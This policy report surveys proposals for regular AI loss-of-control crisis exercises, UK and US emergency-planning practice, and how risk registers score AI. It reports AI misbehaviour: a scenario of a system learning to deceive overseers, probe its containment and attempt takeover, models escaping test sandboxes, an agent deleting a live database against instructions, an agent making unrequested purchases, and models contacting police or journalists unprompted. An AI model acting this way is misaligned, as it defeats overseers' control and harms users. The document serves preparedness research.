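# Proposals to make AI crisis exercises a regular part of national emergency planning

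## How governments plan for and rehearse emergencies

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which officials, and often companies, work through an emergency involving artificial intelligence. Governments already rehearse their responses to pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. Think tanks, legislators and researchers commissioned by governments have proposed regular exercises for AI emergencies as well. Much of the concern is about AI loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his service had to consider autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight, though he added that he was not forecasting film plots. The House of Lords Library quoted him in a briefing for a debate on the subject in January 2026.

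The proposals would fit AI into a planning routine that governments built for older hazards. A flood in England shows how that routine works.

### The planning cycle

In the United Kingdom, the emergency services, local councils and utility companies deal with most emergencies locally, and central government steps in when an emergency is too large or complicated for them. For those cases, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK Government, 2023) assigns each type of emergency to a lead department, the ministry that has to prepare for it and run the response.

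Planning starts with a risk assessment. For floods, officials at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (DEFRA) describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the risk, and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Planners use this scenario to decide how much to prepare. If they know roughly how many homes a bad storm surge could reach, they can work out how many boats, pumps and emergency beds they would want, and where better defences would prevent the most harm. The government keeps its assessment of the most serious risks confidential but publishes an external version, the National Risk Register.

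DEFRA, the environment ministry, leads the response during a flood. The ministry for housing and communities leads the recovery, because the job by then is to rehouse people and repair streets. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lead on floods in their own territories. The lead department has to work out which other ministries it will need and agree with them who does what. Occasionally, no department is the obvious lead. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the ministries, then advises the prime minister on which to appoint and runs the response in the meantime.

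DEFRA also needs a plan that settles in advance who acts on a forecast, who decides on an evacuation and who briefs ministers. Plans for single risks sit under a general crisis doctrine, the Amber Book, which the government condensed into *The Little Amber Book* (2025). The latest edition of the Amber Book gives the centre of government a larger role in catastrophes. The Cabinet Office coordinates the response while the lead department stays in charge of the primary impact, according to the Civil Service World article *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. In its progress report on the recommendations of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government described work to set the trigger point for Cabinet Office involvement in each catastrophic risk.

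In *Exercising Best Practice Guidance*, the UK Resilience Academy (2024) tells planners in public bodies that prepare for emergencies not to rely on a plan until an exercise has shown it to be workable. An exercise director sets the aim, a planner writes a scenario to suit it, and evaluators watch what the participants do. Everyone joins a short debrief before leaving, and a written report follows.

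The report written after an exercise has to lead to changes. The UK Resilience Academy's sample report, about a cyberattack on an office, links each observation to a conclusion and a recommendation. One observation is that managers could not redeploy their staff on the second and third days of the attack. The conclusion is that the organisation had no simple emergency communication system that everyone could reach, and the recommendation is to extend the existing system. A flood exercise might find that a council learned of the evacuation order an hour late, and DEFRA would then rewrite the part of the plan that governs who tells whom. In the United States, the federal *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) describes the same work as a cycle: plan, organise and equip, train, exercise, evaluate and improve, and then plan again.

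### Kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants decide what they would do as a scenario unfolds. In the simplest version, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced version, a facilitator feeds in messages that change the situation. In the Resilience Academy's example, groups of five to eight people from the emergency services, utility companies, a ministry and the voluntary sector respond to each development in a severe weather scenario, and the facilitator may hand out a new forecast to move the scenario forward in time. A morning's exercise will show whether people know their own roles and whether two agencies each believe that the other orders the evacuation, but not whether the radios work or how long the pumps take to arrive.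 Tabletop exercises are cheap, though, and many British agencies usually choose them.

The Academy also describes a more adversarial exercise called a stress test. One group plays the hazard and keeps attacking the plan while another defends it, turn by turn, before a panel of independent experts. The Academy recommends stress tests for unfinished plans, new risks, and risks that are unlikely but very damaging.

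In a command-post exercise, the people who would run the response work in their real control rooms and respond in real time to messages from the exercise staff. FEMA calls the nearest American equivalent a functional exercise, and a table in *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money* shows how much such labels vary between countries. Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2022) says this type tests equipment, information handling and decisions under pressure. One of the Academy's sample objectives is to run a national crisis cell at full capacity for 48 hours, which would expose tired staff and bad handovers that a discussion exercise could not. Field crews are only simulated, so the exercise cannot test whether they could carry out the orders.

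Full-scale exercises, which the British usually call live exercises, also put crews in the field, with boats launching and police officers closing roads. This is the only format that tests the whole chain from decision to action. It is also the most expensive, causes considerable disruption, and carries risks to safety and confidentiality. The Academy suggests holding outdoor exercises outside the winter months, which can make them less realistic because crews may well practise for a winter flood in fair weather.

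Planners must choose how tightly to script an exercise, whatever its format. Ready Scotland points out that a scripted exercise tests chosen parts of a plan thoroughly but gives little evidence of whether the plan can cope with surprises. Free play, where participants' decisions drive events, tests flexibility but may bypass whole sections of the plan that needed checking.

### When exercises become institutional

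A government can hold one exercise, write a good report on it and never hold another. Institutionalising exercises removes that option. It requires a fixed interval between exercises, a named owner, a budget, mandatory participation, and a duty to record the lessons and act on them.

Existing arrangements for familiar hazards meet these conditions unevenly. In 2018, FEMA described the American national exercise programme as a two-year cycle that ended in a national-level exercise. British law is looser about frequency. According to the UK Government's guidance on business continuity, regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 require the main local responders, such as the police and local councils, to provide for exercises in their emergency plans. The plans must state the type and frequency of exercises, according to Ready Scotland's *Exercise introduction*, but the responders choose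 the frequency themselves.

The Cabinet Office directs Britain's national exercise programme, and each exercise has a director who approves its objectives, allocates resources and signs the final report. The Academy warns that an underfunded exercise can collapse without notice. American planners draw up a multi-year schedule, partly to avoid calling on the same few agencies too often.

Participation is the weakest part of the British arrangements. For the largest exercises, the Academy "strongly encouraged" ministers to take part and asked departments to presume that a minister or senior official would attend, but ministers can still decline. The Academy's guidance is neither statutory nor mandatory, so a department can file a report and do nothing more without breaking its rules. American doctrine is stricter, on paper, about acting on lessons. Exercise managers should write an after-action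 report with an improvement plan and track each correction until it is completed. Ready Scotland wants every recommendation to have a named person responsible and a deadline.

### What AI loss of control means

Official definitions of AI loss of control differ in ways that would matter to a duty officer. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment that some 30 governments commissioned, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Taken literally, the European definition could include a model that cheats on a test, which the report's definition would exclude.

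Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle the range. They went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. They sorted these by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and proposed three degrees:

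- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to stop. An AI coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing is one example. OpenAI's Operator agent buying something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option is another.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and operators who take the systems offline still struggle to remove the AI.
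- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is total and permanent, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, because they found no scenario in the literature with such small consequences. An emergency plan can help prevent strict loss of control, but recovery from it is not possible. The cycle of response, recovery and lessons therefore applies only to bounded loss of control, which is the kind an exercise can usefully rehearse.

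The researchers draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They based it on a 2011 American assessment of national risks, in which officials treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. The same officials used a threshold of $100 million for floods and earthquakes, which would have put the line far lower. The researchers say their boundaries are not exact.

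A second weakness, which matters more for planners, is that the researchers used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence because the scenarios contained little information on persistence. Their chart therefore cannot show an event that has cost little so far but is very hard to stop, such as an AI system that has copied itself onto servers in several countries and done little else. A crisis team would want to know about such an event early.

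Planners also need to distinguish loss of control from misuse. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to cause harm and the system complies, so responders can concentrate on finding that person and cutting off their access. The two can overlap. The House of Lords Library notes that people might deliberately design a system to be hard to control, either to do harm or to protect it from interference. An emergency that began as misuse could then continue after the person who started it had lost control of the system.

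Loss of control is harder to distinguish from an ordinary software failure, because knowing the cause is not enough to tell them apart. Many accounts of loss of control begin with misalignment, in which an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could set off the same chain of events, and that malfunctions would still occur even if researchers solved misalignment. An ordinary failure differs in that engineers can end it, by switching the system off or restoring an earlier version, before the damage reaches a national scale.

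### Why loss of control strains the cycle

Flood planning relies on warning time. Forecasters usually see the storm coming, rivers rise over hours or days, and officials tie each stage of the plan to those signs. Loss of control over AI may not provide such signs. The House of Lords Library describes one route in which AI systems make decisions too quickly for anyone to review them. Control could also be lost gradually. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may not be able to say when they lost control, and the damage may come much later. In that case, a department could not activate its plan until people agreed that the emergency had begun.

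Stix and colleagues observe that events in one country, or a handful, could cause a catastrophe that affects every country. British planners have faced a similar problem with radiation from an accident abroad. On the 2023 list, the Foreign Office looks after British nationals overseas, and the energy ministry deals with the effects in Great Britain. This arrangement gives the government no power to shut down the foreign reactor, and it would give none over a data centre in another country.

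Local emergency services can see a flood for themselves, but an AI system may well go wrong inside the company that built it, where only employees can read the logs or shut it down. RAND, a research organisation commissioned by the British government to study the problem, therefore assigned much of the containment work to developers. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, it also asked governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. Any exercise that left the companies out would miss the first hours of the emergency. Governments have required private operators to rehearse before. Ready Scotland, for example, lists separate legal requirements for major industrial hazards, pipelines, nuclear sites and airports.

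Planners have no past AI emergency on the scale they fear. DEFRA can study old floods, and the Academy advises scenario writers to practise on historical events. For AI, planners have the 12 scenarios for which Stix and colleagues could estimate costs, and the least costly comes to about $30 billion. The researchers found no costed scenario for smaller national emergencies, between the $1.4 billion threshold and that figure, though a government might plausibly face one of those first. So an AI exercise may have to serve a different purpose from a flood exercise, which usually tests an existing plan. Officials rehearsing AI loss of control may have no plan to test, and would be using the exercise to find out what one should contain, much as the Academy suggests using stress tests.

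## Who has proposed AI crisis exercises and what they ask for

Most proposals for AI crisis exercises come from outside government, from consultants, academics and think tanks in Washington and London. The first date from 2024, and parts of them are out of date because the American rules and agencies they were written around have changed. Later proposals are more precise about who should take part but still vague about how often exercises should be held. Several organisations have meanwhile held their own.

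### The first requests, in 2024

The US State Department commissioned the earliest proposal, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), from Gladstone AI, an AI safety company. Work started in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat. Harris, Harris and Beall consulted more than 200 people before delivering the plan in February 2024, including American, British and Canadian officials and staff of the leading AI companies. The cover states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the US government.

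Most of the plan concerns regulation, starting with interim safeguards, followed by a new federal agency with licensing powers and then international law. Preparedness is the second of its five "lines of effort". Under it, the government would set up interagency working groups, train officials, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and develop a framework of "indications and warnings" for AI incidents. In intelligence work, that phrase means the signs that analysts agree in advance to treat as evidence of a coming attack. The plan's summary does not mention exercises, but the plan does cover planning and training, which American doctrine puts before exercises.

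It also proposes restricting AI development to give emergency planners more warning time. Harris and colleagues define a "breakout timeline" as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, an AI system equal to the best in existence. Their example rules would keep that time at 18 months for a model on the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, under worst-case assumptions. Regulators would later adjust the figure to the lead time that contingency planners needed, whereas flood planners have to accept whatever warning the weather gives them. The GPT-4 example is out of date, and the scheme does not work without a regulator to enforce the limits.

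In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues, who are academics and independent researchers, made ten recommendations to the whole federal government. These include "regular drills" to check that the response system works, after which officials would correct the plans.

The drills are easiest to understand alongside the paper's loss-of-control scenario. An AI company has a system that makes its research two or three times faster, and the system's successor makes it about ten times faster. The company fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, so it lets the new system do much of the research. Tests suggest that the system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can find flaws in the software that contains it. Staff also adopt the system's suggestions for improving its own containment without fully understanding why they should work. The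 safety team asks for a slowdown, and management refuses. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and it eventually attempts a takeover.

Little is left to rehearse once the rapid acceleration begins, and Wasil and colleagues place the useful moment for intervention much earlier. Under their plan, officials would spend the first 48 hours after noticing the signs halting development, bringing AI and security experts together, and securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who copies them can use to run the model. They identify three ways this could go wrong. A company might notice a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test, and the reporting rules of the time did not oblige it to tell anyone in that case. A junior official might receive the news and not know whom to tell. A senior official might hear it and not see why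 an AI system that is good at AI research is a security problem. A drill can expose the second and third failures cheaply, because it only has to follow a message up through the government.

Wasil and colleagues also proposed an AI emergency preparedness office, modeled on the White House office for pandemic preparedness, to write the plans. They called for regular drills but did not say who should run them or how often.

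In October 2024, as Florida prepared for Hurricane Milton, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, appealed to Congress and the administration in *Preparedness* (2024). It noted that agencies already hold war games about natural disasters, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and argued that they should extend these to disasters involving advanced AI and need more money to do so. Besides the hurricane, the Center cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that July, which disabled millions of Windows computers and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. It did not specify which agency should go first.

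### Exercises by outside organisations

Three months later, on 30 January 2025, the Center held its own exercise with emergency-call and public safety officials, federal agencies and national associations. It took place at an operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, that houses several of the county's emergency services. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the scenarios used AI tools that were already available, along with threats that experts expected within six to twelve months. The harms ranged from slower responses to long shutdowns. Participants discussed how to keep ahead of malicious actors, so the exercise was mainly about misuse. Its strength was that real responders took part, in a building where some of them would work during an emergency. However, the Center's account describes the discussion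 only in general terms and lists no corrections to make.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, dealt more directly with loss of control in an exercise on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. Participants played the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, among others, and had to decide how to verify the reports and what response would be proportionate.

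One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) records that he also said it seemed impossible to write a plan covering every threat. The results went into the Institute's own research on loss of control, which a private foundation funds, and no government agency was required to act on them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets out RAND's broader recommendations for governments and AI developers.

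### Detailed requests in London and Washington

By the autumn of 2025, the requests had become more specific about law and institutions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in late September, to coincide with the governing Labour Party's annual conference. It was addressed to the British government, which was planning an AI bill. TIME reported that it made 34 proposals, including regular preparedness exercises by officials.

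*Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the Centre's framework, which is modelled on Britain's approach to biological security and has four objectives: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Exercises are part of preparation. The government would regularly test and improve the response of the "whole of society", and leading AI companies would take part. Under the response objective, ministers would gain powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis. Preparation and response depend on each other. For example, rehearsing an order to withdraw a model is not much use if no minister has the power to give it.

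Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting that more dangerous models will be in wider use than one would like. The proposals would prepare the country for the consequences and leave the models unregulated. Harris and colleagues had wanted both preparedness and licensing, but Shaffer Shane offered preparedness as something a government could do without licensing. That makes the proposal easier for a government to accept, especially one anxious not to offend Washington, but it also means that much more depends on the exercises.

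*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published on 20 November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reflects a similar political calculation. In January the Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and with it the reporting requirements that Wasil and colleagues had wanted to strengthen. In June it had turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its AI Action Plan of July favoured innovation over restrictive rules. CNAS argued that preparedness served innovation too, because a badly handled accident could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned it against nuclear power.

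The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) makes the most complete request of the group. Under its proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, would lead regular tabletop exercises with participants from government, companies and nonprofit organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the leading AI companies would supply technical advice. CNAS chose CISA because the agency had already run similar exercises. In June 2024 CISA, through its collaboration with industry, held an AI exercise with the FBI, the National Security Agency and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, while Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers. It held another that September. CISA used both exercises to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information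 about AI security incidents.

CNAS also suggested testing whether AI companies could cope with a simulated shock, as regulators do with banks. It proposed an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to compel evidence, which would review real incidents and near misses. An earlier board for cyber incidents, which had neither full-time members nor that power, completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

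CISA's expertise is in cyberattacks, however, which may well shape what it rehearses. CNAS wanted the agency's playbooks to define "AI incidents" as attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that threaten infrastructure or national security. Loss of control would have to fit into the last group, alongside ordinary malfunctions.

### Exercises with officials in 2026

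Senior officials have since begun to take part, mainly in exercises that others designed. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed one exercise and ran it in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, which centred on FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model that criminals were exploiting for large-scale cyberattacks.

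The Future Society, a nonprofit, now works with federal officials, congressional staff, American state agencies and their European counterparts to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. It notes that California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reports, but that "reporting is not response" and that no American federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Participants in such a test may discover that a company must report an incident but that nobody is responsible for acting on the report.

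In *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, Aldane reported in July 2026 on a set of possible futures from the Government Office for Science. Civil servants can use them to check whether a policy would still make sense if AI developed in different ways. This can resemble a crisis exercise, but it doesn't involve practising a response.

On 12 October 2026 the British government went some way towards what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Narayan said the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks, an argument the think tanks had been making for two years. The Cabinet Office presented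 the package to the press the same day in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### What the requests leave open

The table lists the requests alongside the exercises that outside organisations ran. "Not stated" means that the proposal, or the published account of it, does not address the point.

| Source | How often | Who runs it | Who takes part | Scenario | Voluntary or required by law | What happens to the lessons |
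|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | No exercises in the summary; training instead | Not stated | Federal officials | Incidents involving advanced AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | "Regular" | Not stated | Federal staff | Loss of control, stolen model weights, biological weapons | Not stated | Officials update the plans |
| Center for AI Policy, appeal, 2024 | Not stated | Agencies that already hold war games | Government agencies | AI disasters, especially attacks on infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated |
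| Center for AI Policy, exercise, 2025 | Once | The Center, with Fairfax County | Emergency-call, public safety and federal officials | AI threats to emergency services | Voluntary | Not stated |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Once | The Institute | Symposium participants playing officials | Possible loss of control at an AI company | Voluntary | Feed the Institute's research |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2025 | "Regularly" | Government; no body named | Officials and leading AI companies | AI security incidents, such as disrupted infrastructure | Proposed for an AI bill | Government improves its response |
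| CNAS, 2025 | "Regular" | CISA | Government, companies, nonprofits | AI incidents, beginning with cybersecurity | Voluntary | Feed the playbooks |
| The Future Society, current | Continuing, no interval | The Future Society | Federal, congressional, state and transatlantic officials | National security crises under existing AI laws | Voluntary | Not stated |

Four of these texts, by Wasil and colleagues, the Center for AI Policy, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CNAS, ask a government to hold exercises. Only CNAS names an agency to run them. None of the three American texts sets an interval, and neither TIME nor Gevao reports one for the British proposal. An official could hold drills eight years apart and still claim to have followed the advice of Wasil and colleagues.

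The missing interval may be partly deliberate, since the right one is hard to determine. America's national exercise programme has run on a two-year cycle. CNAS notes that in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order and the resulting AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. A scenario written at the start of a two-year cycle could therefore be badly out of date by the end. Officials could hold a small exercise every few months and a large one every two years, or hold one whenever a new model passed an agreed level of ability. The second option would suit the "triggers" that Wasil and colleagues wanted in their emergency plans, but they did not extend the idea to drills.

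The proposals also do little to compel participation. Exercises need company engineers most, but under the American proposals they would attend only if their employers let them. The British proposal is stronger because it is meant for legislation.

Loss of control is less prominent in the table than the debate about AI risk would suggest. Wasil and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario, and the Institute for Security and Technology ran one with people standing in for officials. CISA's exercises led to a cybersecurity playbook, the Fairfax County exercise dealt with threats to emergency services, and the European exercise opened with criminals. Misuse is easier to stage because officials already know what to do about criminals. Real officials have therefore had less practice in these exercises with loss of control, where there is no culprit to arrest.

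### The argument for rehearsing, and the evidence for it

Supporters of AI crisis exercises disagree about regulation but mostly agree on why the exercises are needed. An AI emergency might develop before officials understood what was happening, and once they did, they might not know who had the authority to act. Most of the people who understood the system would work for the company that built it. Supporters therefore want officials and engineers to meet and practise together beforehand.

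The evidence for the first step concerns speed more than surprise. Federal rules typically take two to three years from proposal to completion, according to CNAS, while AI abilities can change within months. That is a good reason to write plans in advance, but it does not show that an emergency would come without warning, because officials can watch a steady trend. Wasil and colleagues give a shorter timetable, from a few days to a few months, based on assumptions they list openly, including that AI systems able to do AI research could rapidly accelerate progress. They claim only that these assumptions are plausible.

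Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided evidence that was not available in 2024. In a later comment for CNAS, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan described an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and getting onto the internet without authorisation. In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported an "unsanctioned incident" during its own cyber testing, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models showed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). Models can evidently go beyond the limits their testers set. But both incidents came to light in tests, and a government could write such warnings into its plans as a reason to activate them.

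Hurricane Milton is a poor match for the claim about warning, because Florida's governor declared an emergency in more than 80 percent of the state's counties days before the storm made landfall. The CrowdStrike failure is a better match because it came without warning, but it was an ordinary software fault, and the company that caused it had every reason to help fix it.

The second step, unclear authority, is easier to check because it depends on whether a plan exists. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that AI risks were absent from the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's review of its readiness for disasters, and The Future Society still finds no federal plan for a dangerous AI system. Huang's remark after the simulation in Washington adds little evidence, since the participants were playing officials, and real officials may know of arrangements that the players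 did not. The gap is narrower in Britain, where the Cabinet Office runs the response when no department is the obvious lead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained mainly about legal powers. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials might pull the levers and find them "not really attached to anything". This was a forecast about old laws that no government had yet tried to use in an AI emergency, and an exercise that included government lawyers would be an inexpensive way to test it.

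CNAS supports its third step with evidence about how companies behave. In November 2025, AI companies were sharing information with the federal government voluntarily, and some had reasons not to. One developer reportedly received legal advice against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Openness could also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to the police or journalists. Later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic was the one that had disclosed it.

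At least in Britain, the government depends less on companies than it used to. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and it reported the August incident from its own testing. But testing a model is different from watching what it does inside the company every day. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues worried that government testers might never see the most advanced systems companies use internally, because access was voluntary.

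The argument that exercises would help with these problems rests mostly on analogy. Wasil and colleagues took their idea for a preparedness office from pandemic planning and their idea for inspectors inside AI companies from nuclear safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience drew on biological security and the lessons of COVID-19. CNAS drew on cybersecurity, where it could cite two AI exercises that had taken place. Those exercises led to a playbook, but nobody has yet had to use it in a national-scale AI emergency.

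Chatham House (2026), a paper from the London think tank on how governments could handle an AI crisis, draws on the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, the global financial crisis and COVID-19. It recommends direct channels between technical experts in different countries, like the Cold War "red phones" between leaders, and tools such as protocols for shutting down a model. It observes that during WannaCry, experts could work together outside the constraints of national politics. They could do so partly because the malware was on computers all over the world, where they could examine it, just as doctors could take samples of the coronavirus from their own patients. If only the developer can inspect an AI system, outside experts would depend on the company's engineers, and under CNAS's proposal the company could keep those engineers out of the exercises.

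## How national risk registers treat AI loss of control

Britain's National Risk Register has no entry for AI loss of control. The government treats AI as a gradual pressure on the country, and the science ministry lists loss-of-control scenarios in its own register.

### How a risk gets onto the British register

The public register draws on the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the government shares with local resilience forums, where police, councils and other responders plan together. Officials find candidate risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

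The lead department's worst-case scenario for each risk has to be specific enough to plan against. For river flooding, officials assume a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They leave out versions of the flood they consider highly unlikely.

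The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The method chapter of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives this period as five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorist attacks. The 2026 guide keeps this rule and explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly. The rule is the source of both the Cabinet Office's phrase "two to five years" and the two-year period that some writers on AI preparedness give for every risk.

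The estimates also come from different methods. For a storm or an accident, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets. In both cases, officials convert the resulting percentage to a score from 1 to 5. They also score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine those scores into one figure. The UK government's published bands for likelihood, deaths and cost are as follows.

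| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The official documents set no minimum likelihood for the register, although some descriptions of it mention one. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, and the 2025 register uses it for risks such as a fire at a major industrial site. Officials exclude improbable events earlier, when they choose the scenario, and they have published no cut-off for doing so. The intelligence yardstick printed beside the scores defines "highly unlikely" as a chance of 5 to 25 percent. If officials applied it to the scenarios, it would rule out much of the register.

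Panels of outside experts then review each assessment under an independent chair. They add evidence, point out uncertainty and look for inconsistent scores. Every score has a confidence rating, and lines extending from the dot on each risk's individual chart show how far off the dot might be.

In the published register, officials group the most sensitive risks by theme and print only the average score for each group. They leave out some highly sensitive areas entirely. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public register what the classified assessment contains on AI. Since 2025 officials have updated the classified version on a rolling basis, so a department can add a risk without waiting for a new edition.

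### Scoring an AI scenario

The published bands can be used to score the lockout scenario from Stix and colleagues, in which an AI system disrupts hospitals and ports. Their cheapest costed scenario came to about $30 billion, so this one would cost at least that. If all the damage fell in Britain, it would exceed £20 billion and score 5 for economic cost. The register counts mainly domestic harm, so if only a tenth of the damage fell in Britain, the cost would be in the low billions and score 4.

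Officials would score deaths separately. A few dozen deaths from delayed hospital treatment would score 2 or 3, and more than 1,000 would score 5. The overall score would depend on how officials combined the dimensions, but the 2026 guide describes impact as driven by the most severe consequences, which suggests a 4 or 5 here.

Likelihood is much harder to score. The register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so the score depends partly on whether officials call the event malicious. No official estimate is public, but suppose, for illustration, that the expert panel settled on 0.3 percent a year. The likelihood would be about 0.6 percent over two years, a score of 2, or about 1.5 percent over five years, a score of 3. Loss of control fits neither category well. Without a human attacker, officials have no intent of the usual kind to weigh, although a misaligned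 system might behave much like an adversary. They also lack the decades of records that exist for floods. They would probably choose the five-year method, since the register reserves "malicious" for malign actors who seek to do harm, and would then have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the likelihood.

Even a much lower estimate of likelihood would not exclude the scenario from the register. The 2025 register includes a civil nuclear accident and a release of radiation from an overseas nuclear site, both with catastrophic impact and a likelihood at the low end of the scale. An AI scenario with a 0.1 percent chance over five years could be placed in the same part of the matrix.

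Officials would probably not score strict loss of control, such as human extinction, because they could discard it as too unlikely when they wrote the scenario. If they did score it, the scale would fail to reflect most of its importance, because the top band for deaths begins at just over 1,000 and has no upper limit. An event with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 2,000 people, an expected loss of two lives, would score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. An event with the same chance of killing all of Britain's roughly 69 million people, an expected loss of about 69,000, would receive the same scores.

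This matters most for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because an official who compared the two dots would have no reason to spend more on preventing extinction than on preventing the smaller disaster.

### Where officials have put AI

Britain's national risk assessment used to include slow-moving risks. Earlier guidance for the classified version, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), covered chronic risks, such as modern slavery and child sexual abuse, whose harm accumulates rather than arriving in a single event. Under the guidance, departments had to write the worst-case scenario for such a risk as an increase or decrease over a stated period.

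The government later removed chronic risks from the classified assessment, and the 2020 register was the last public edition to include them. The 2025 edition covers only acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. It lists 89, and none is an AI emergency. The method chapter has a table of chronic risks, with an entry on impacts from AI's use and capability. Officials gave two examples of possible impacts, the spread of harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, reduced economic competitiveness. They also acknowledged that AI's effects span chronic and acute risks.

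The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, gives a fuller treatment and covers 26 risks, including AI. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probability scores worked poorly for problems with no clear beginning or end. They used futures workshops to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another.

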